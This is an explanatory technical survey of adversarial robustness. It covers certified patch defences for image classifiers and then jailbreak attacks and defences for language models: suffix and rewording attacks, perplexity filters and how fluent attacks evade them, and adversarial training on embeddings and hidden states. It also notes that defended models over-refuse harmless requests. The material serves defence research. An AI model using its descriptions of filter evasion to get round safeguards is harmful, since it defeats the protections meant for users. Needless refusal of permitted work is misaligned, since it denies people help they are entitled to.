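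Small-norm attacks are also a minimum test of robustness to the attackers in the second row. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make a tiny one, so a model that fails against tiny changes also fails against this attacker. A model that passes the test may still fail against larger changes, as in the background attack.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his co-authors about the test set attack. He argues that designers should choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, training on PGD examples lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7.9 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by 42.3. If a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers, the PGD-trained network is better overall when

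$$42.3\,p > 7.9\,(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 16%. This is a sensible way to compare the two networks, but it assumes that the attackers keep to the budget of 8/255. One who can alter the background won't.

Small-norm attacks can show that a model is weak, but a better score against them is poor evidence of security against attackers with more freedom. Goodfellow and colleagues originally hoped that solving the simple problem of defending against these attacks would help with harder ones. By 2018, the best defences were trained directly on small-norm attacks, and the improvement didn't seem to carry over to harder problems.

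### Certifying an image against every patch

The patch attack is easier to defend against than most of these attacks because it is precisely limited to one region of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses masks that each hide part of the image. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and chooses the masks so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is, but it is difficult to tell which one does.

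Suppose an image is a row of nine pixels, each between −10 and 10, and the classifier answers "dog" if their sum is positive and "cat" otherwise. In the original image every pixel is 1, so the answer is "dog". A patch covers two neighbouring pixels. The masks hide pixels 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and 7–9, and hidden pixels count as 0. Every possible patch fits inside one of these masks.

We can try two attacks on pixels 4 and 5. The first sets both pixels to −10. The second sets pixel 4 to −10 and pixel 5 to 10. The undefended classifier still classifies the input correctly under the second attack, but the change interferes with the masks.

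| Hidden pixels | First attack: sum | Label | Second attack: sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | −16 | cat | 4 | dog |
| 3–5 | 6 | dog | 6 | dog |
| 5–7 | −5 | cat | −5 | cat |
| 7–9 | −16 | cat | 4 | dog |

If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority label and combines it with every mask in the set, one at a time. If all the resulting two-mask labels agree, it returns that label. If they don't, it ignores the first mask's label. If it ignores all the labels that differ from the majority, it returns the majority label.

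Under the first attack, the mask on 3–5 disagrees with the majority. Adding the second masks gives sums of 4, 6, 4 and 3, which all mean "dog", so PatchCleanser returns "dog" even though the other three masks give "cat". Under the second attack, the mask on 5–7 disagrees. Adding a second mask on 3–5 gives a sum of 4, or "dog", but the label is still "cat" with the other second masks. PatchCleanser therefore ignores the mask on 5–7 and returns the majority label, "dog".

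This works for any patch if the classifier labels the original image correctly under every pair of masks. In the example, two masks hide at most six pixels, so the sum is at least 3 and the condition holds. The proof has three steps:

- The mask that hides the patch gives the right label, so the masks can't all agree on a wrong one.
- If a dissenting mask gives a wrong label, one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. The two-mask labels then disagree or are all right, so PatchCleanser never returns the wrong one.
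- If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch is a dissenter, and all of its two-mask labels are right. PatchCleanser returns that label.

To certify an image, a tester checks every pair of masks on the unaltered version. The default 36 masks give 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself. The check requires no attack, so the result doesn't depend on which objective an attacker would use or how well it would be optimised.

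The table gives the share of ImageNet images that Xiang and colleagues certified with a vision transformer. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 84% for the three smallest patches.

| Square patch, share of the image | Certified |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% | 46.1% |
| 25% | 20.5% |

The best earlier defence certified 26.0% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the defender assumed. The shape and number of patches also matter. On 500 images, PatchCleanser certified 63.2% against one square patch covering 2% of the image, but only 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

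### Patch defences since 2025

PatchCleanser works with any classifier in principle, but the classifier has to be able to recognise masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) used it to protect two traffic-sign classifiers against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images. When the classifiers had also trained on masked images, these figures rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The paper also reports 80.9% and 85.7% accuracy against real adversarial patches. Unlike the certified figures, these depend on how the patches were made, and the patches were designed to fool the undefended classifiers.

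Other work extends the method to new tasks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) applies double masking to classifiers that give an image several labels. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that may already contain a patch when they reach a deployed system, whereas PatchCleanser's check needs the original image and its correct label.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only one round of masks and reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% for a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, against PatchCleanser's 62.1%. Its masks hide every possible patch exactly $k$ times. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that label, on the assumption that it comes from the images in which the patch was hidden.

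This rule doesn't seem sufficient for a guarantee. In the nine-pixel example, each patch fits inside exactly one mask, so $k$ is 1. Under the second attack, "cat" appears exactly once and the rule returns it, although the classifier labels the original image correctly under every mask. Using each mask six times, a layout Lyu and colleagues propose, doesn't help, because "cat" then appears exactly six times. Their theorems show how many masks are needed to cover every patch, but not that the vote is right. Unless their certification includes a further check, the 75.5% isn't a guarantee in the same sense as the 62.1%.

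### Refusing to answer

A defence can also abstain when it suspects an attack. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, only has to detect a patch, so it is easier to certify. Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences at about 84% accuracy on unaltered images, and both certified about 60% of images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. Minority Reports could reach 74.3% by giving up some accuracy on unaltered images. But an attacker can make it abstain every time, which is a problem for a self-driving car with nobody to take over.

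*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", but was not allowed to make a confident mistake. It also had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs correctly.

Attackers had full access to the model and could submit any image, however they made it. They succeeded if every human judge agreed that the image was clearly a bird and the model classified it as a bicycle, or the reverse. The correct label came from the judges instead of from a limit on the perturbation. Swapping in a real picture of the other class therefore didn't help, because the correct label changed too. Static didn't help either, because the judges wouldn't accept it as either class.

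One such image was enough to break a defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money, and the other half was set aside for attackers. The organisers planned to begin this phase only after defences had beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up round. There seems to be no public record of anyone winning the main prize.

The rules match Gilmer and colleagues' argument well, but they set an extremely high standard. Suppose a model makes a confident mistake on one ordinary photograph in 10,000. An attacker who tries 10,000 suitable photographs has a 63% chance of finding a mistake without altering anything. A model that fails once in 100 photographs would also lose, so the contest wouldn't show that the first model was a hundred times more reliable. A robustness curve can show partial improvements, but only for the kinds of change that its norm can measure.

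## Language models, where text has no natural perturbation size

A large language model takes text, called a prompt, and writes a continuation. Developers train most of these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that get a harmful answer anyway. An attack without a size limit needs another criterion for what counts as an error, as with unrestricted images. For language models, that criterion applies to the output and is hard to state precisely.

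### Why the image formulations don't fit

A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but the smallest possible edit to text adds, removes or replaces a whole token, which is a word or piece of a word. Such an edit can reverse the meaning, as when "not" is removed from "do not take with alcohol", while a translation can replace every token and keep the meaning. The number of altered tokens is therefore a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed.

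A harmful request also has no original that the attacker must stay close to. Image attacks needed a size limit because the right label depends on the image, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that a harmful answer is wrong whatever the prompt. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that people don't check the prompts, so an attacker gains little by hiding the change.

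Success is also hard to define. Early studies searched the output for particular phrases, and later ones mostly use another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues object that such judges fall short of human judgement, and that many setups count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A judge may also favour a defence whose output filter resembles the judge.

Two papers report very different success rates for the same attack, which rewords requests, on the same undefended model, Llama3-8B. The rate is 8.9% in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) and 67.5% in *MixAT* (2025). The judges that scored the attacks may not explain the whole gap, since the requests and attack settings may also have differed. But Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of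 the successes their judge recorded may be false, although its designers had tried to minimise such mistakes.

Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers seeking to advance scientific understanding should work on narrower problems with formal definitions. One objection is that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones, and they accept that researchers could have set artificial limits, such as a prefix of fixed length. Another is that preventing harmful output should be easier than classifying images, because the output is wrong in every context. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They grant that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case. Their advice is sound for comparing defences, though narrow problems would have the same weakness as small-norm tests on images.

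### Three substitutes for size

The number of altered tokens is the closest equivalent of the L0 norm. In a common version, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and chooses a fixed number of tokens to follow it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so no attack can try them all. Jain and colleagues point out that controlling more tokens may not help an attacker with limited computing power, because it also enlarges the search. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, and allowed 513,000 model evaluations in their tests.

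A defence can protect against longer suffixes than those used in training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that the protected length grows with the square of the training length, so doubling the training length should quadruple the protected length. This finding doesn't cover attackers who reword the request instead of adding a suffix.

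Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. If the model gives token $x_i$ the probability $p_i$ after reading the tokens before it, the perplexity of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is the cube root of $2 \times 4 \times 8$, which is 4, the same as if the model were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. If the last probability is 1/8,000 instead, the perplexity is 40.

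A perplexity limit applies the same threshold to every prompt, much as every image's pixels must lie between 0 and 1. It doesn't measure distance from an original, which suits harmful requests, but it only rules out text that isn't fluent.

The third substitute is a norm on changes to the model's internal numbers. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its layers then compute further lists called hidden states. An attack can change these numbers by any amount, so gradients and projection work as they do for images. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) lets each token's embedding move by up to ε in L2 norm.

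Most points within the budget don't correspond to any text, and real edits can fall far outside it. Suppose two tokens have embeddings of length 1 at right angles. Replacing one with the other is a change of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to 0.05 of the average embedding length for two of their models, which is about 28 times smaller than that change. Even if every token in a 100-token prompt moved by 0.05, the total L2 change would be only 0.5. Related words may have closer embeddings, but a defence trained this way mostly relies on its protection extending beyond the changes used in training.

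Limits on hidden-state perturbations are hard to compare across papers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses an L2 limit of 6.0 and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0, but they use different models and layers, whose hidden states may differ in typical size. Values of the confidence margin κ are similarly hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the logits.

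*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets the radius for embeddings to infinity and limits only the number of attack steps. This is an unpenalised attack that stops early. If each step has length $\alpha$, $T$ steps can move a point at most $\alpha T$, so the step limit still acts as a budget.

### Perplexity filters

Jain and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against 20-token gibberish suffixes produced by an optimiser with no fluency constraint. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter let all of those requests through and left the model to refuse them. Across five models, it caught at least 99% of the prompts with suffixes.

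A second version checks the prompt in windows of 10 tokens, because a long ordinary prompt can hide a short improbable stretch. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, followed by 10 tokens, each with a probability of 1/20,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 80, so a filter with a threshold of 100 would miss it, but the last window has a perplexity of 20,000.

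The basic filter flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the windowed filter catches every attack, it raises about 89 false alarms for each real attack. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting that many prompts untenable and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences.

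They also tried an attack designed to evade the filter. It minimised a weighted sum of the attack loss and the perplexity, like the joint objectives used against image detectors. At the largest perplexity weight they considered usable, almost all suffixes passed the basic filter but only 20% passed the windowed one. The attack at that weight was hardly more effective than the plain request. They warned that this might reflect the weakness of text optimisers at the time.

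*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reduces the defender's task to preventing a model from writing the word "purple", so it is clear whether an attack succeeded. A perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary attack strings from natural prompts, but strings optimised to evade the filter had much lower perplexity than the natural prompts.

Fluent attacks can get past a perplexity filter without being designed to evade it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable attack text and poorly on readable text. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks succeeded.

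The filter is still useful against the attacks it was built for, and it may need almost no extra computation because the model already calculates these probabilities. But code, web addresses and mathematics also have high perplexity, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documents and multilingual text. In its main test of a different detector, the paper matches the perplexity of the harmless prompts to that of the attacks. This is a good precaution, because a detector could otherwise score well just by recognising unusual text.

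### Training on perturbed embeddings and hidden states

Adversarial training needs a new attack for every example, but Jain and colleagues noted that a single optimised text attack could take hours. They instead trained on adversarial prompts written by people, and optimised attacks still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time.

Xhonneux and colleagues made the training attack cheaper by running it on the embeddings. Let $x$ be the embeddings of a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer and $r$ a refusal. The attack finds the permitted change $\delta^*$ that makes $h$ most likely, and training then minimises

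$$-\log P_\theta(r \mid x+\delta^*) + \log P_\theta(h \mid x+\delta^*) - \log P_\theta(u \mid v)$$

where $u$ is a good answer to a harmless prompt $v$. The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third keeps the model useful. This is adversarial training with a targeted fixed-budget attack. (The formula leaves out the weights on the terms.)

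The second term can fall without limit, since a probability can always get closer to zero. In early trials it tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switch the term off once it falls below a threshold, much as the floor in the Carlini–Wagner loss removes the reward for extra confidence. Hu and colleagues later found that removing such thresholds improved robustness.

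Making one training example takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on optimised suffixes. The benefit depends on the attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues used a related loss without any perturbation, the success rate of suffix attacks on the Gemma model fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to hidden states. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb them at four layers, each with its own L2 limit, and only at the prompt tokens. They expect this to work better than perturbing the input because hidden states represent more abstract features. They choose the limits by trying several values.

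### How well the protection carries over to text

The text attacks in these tests include GCG, which searches for a suffix, and PAIR, which has another language model reword the request. The table gives their success rates before and after Xhonneux and colleagues trained four models on perturbed embeddings.

| Model | Suffix, before | Suffix, after | Rewording, before | Rewording, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
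| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 90% | 77.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 42.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Each test used 40 requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Protection carried over well to suffix attacks but much less reliably to rewording attacks. Factors other than the perturbation also matter, because a variant with a different loss and other changed settings reduced the success rate of rewording attacks on Phi-3-Mini from 40% to 0%.

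Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks, with a p-value of 0.0075. Those figures imply a sample of only four models, and the correlation doesn't cover attacks that reword the prompt. Embedding attacks with no size limit broke every model, which is more useful evidence because it suggests that the training hadn't simply masked the gradients.

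*MixAT* compares several kinds of training on another model, Zephyr-7B. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any attack in the study succeeded on it.

| Training | Suffix | Rewording | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Optimised suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 12.5% | 55% | 67.5% |
| Perturbed hidden states | 45% | 85% | 97.5% |
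| Reworded requests | 55% | 15% | 77.5% |
| Reworded requests or perturbed embeddings | 10% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Reworded requests with perturbed embeddings | 12.5% | 0% | 15% |

*MixAT* proposes the method in the last row, which rewords some of the requests and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded text, so the budget is centred on the new wording rather than the original. Most of the improvement comes from training on both kinds of attack, since alternating between them already reduces the last column to 22.5%. Assuming 40 requests again, the further drop to 15% is three requests.

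The hidden-state row may understate the method's effect, because the study retrained the model itself. On Llama3-8B, what appears to be the model published by Sheshadri and colleagues did better, cutting the success rate of suffix attacks from 47.5% to 0% and of rewording attacks from 67.5% to 20%. In their own tests, the rate for rewording fell from 8.9% to 3.3%. The rates differ widely between the two studies, but in both the defence cut the success of rewording by roughly two thirds. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their model on perturbed embeddings, so the results can't separate the effects of the two methods.

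Attack success rates don't show whether a defence makes a model refuse too many harmless requests. After embedding training, Phi-3-Mini answered 65% of 40 harmless requests, down from 97.5%. These requests shared the grammatical style of the harmful training data, which suggests that the model had partly learned to refuse that style. *MixAT* reduced Llama3-8B's score from 98% to 40% on a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

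### Covering more prompts instead of a larger radius

To explain why adversarial training on embeddings helps defend against text attacks, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses simplified models that learn from examples in their prompts. It also adds a term to the training objective.

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the choice of prompts. Training covers the neighbourhood of each prompt in a fixed dataset, but a translated or reworded request can lie outside all of those neighbourhoods. Adversarial training on images leaves similar gaps between training examples, but the variety of language makes them much harder to fill.

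Text-based training has this problem too. *CHASE* (2026) trained one model on PAIR's rewordings and another on a more varied set of attacks, with everything else the same. Training on PAIR's rewordings protected well against PAIR but much less against attacks that work differently. It reduced attack success by 28.6% on average, compared with 43.2% for the varied set.

Hu and colleagues use a generative model to produce many varied prompts that fit each harmful answer, then apply embedding training around each prompt. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that if the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, the average worst-case loss on generated prompts differs from that on real ones by at most $2M\tau$, where $\tau$ measures how much the two sets of prompts differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. But the two averages can't differ by more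 than $2M$ anyway, so the bound is useful only if $\tau$ is well below 1. Small differences in token probabilities compound over a long prompt, so $\tau$ may well be close to 1, in which case the evidence for the method is its experimental results.
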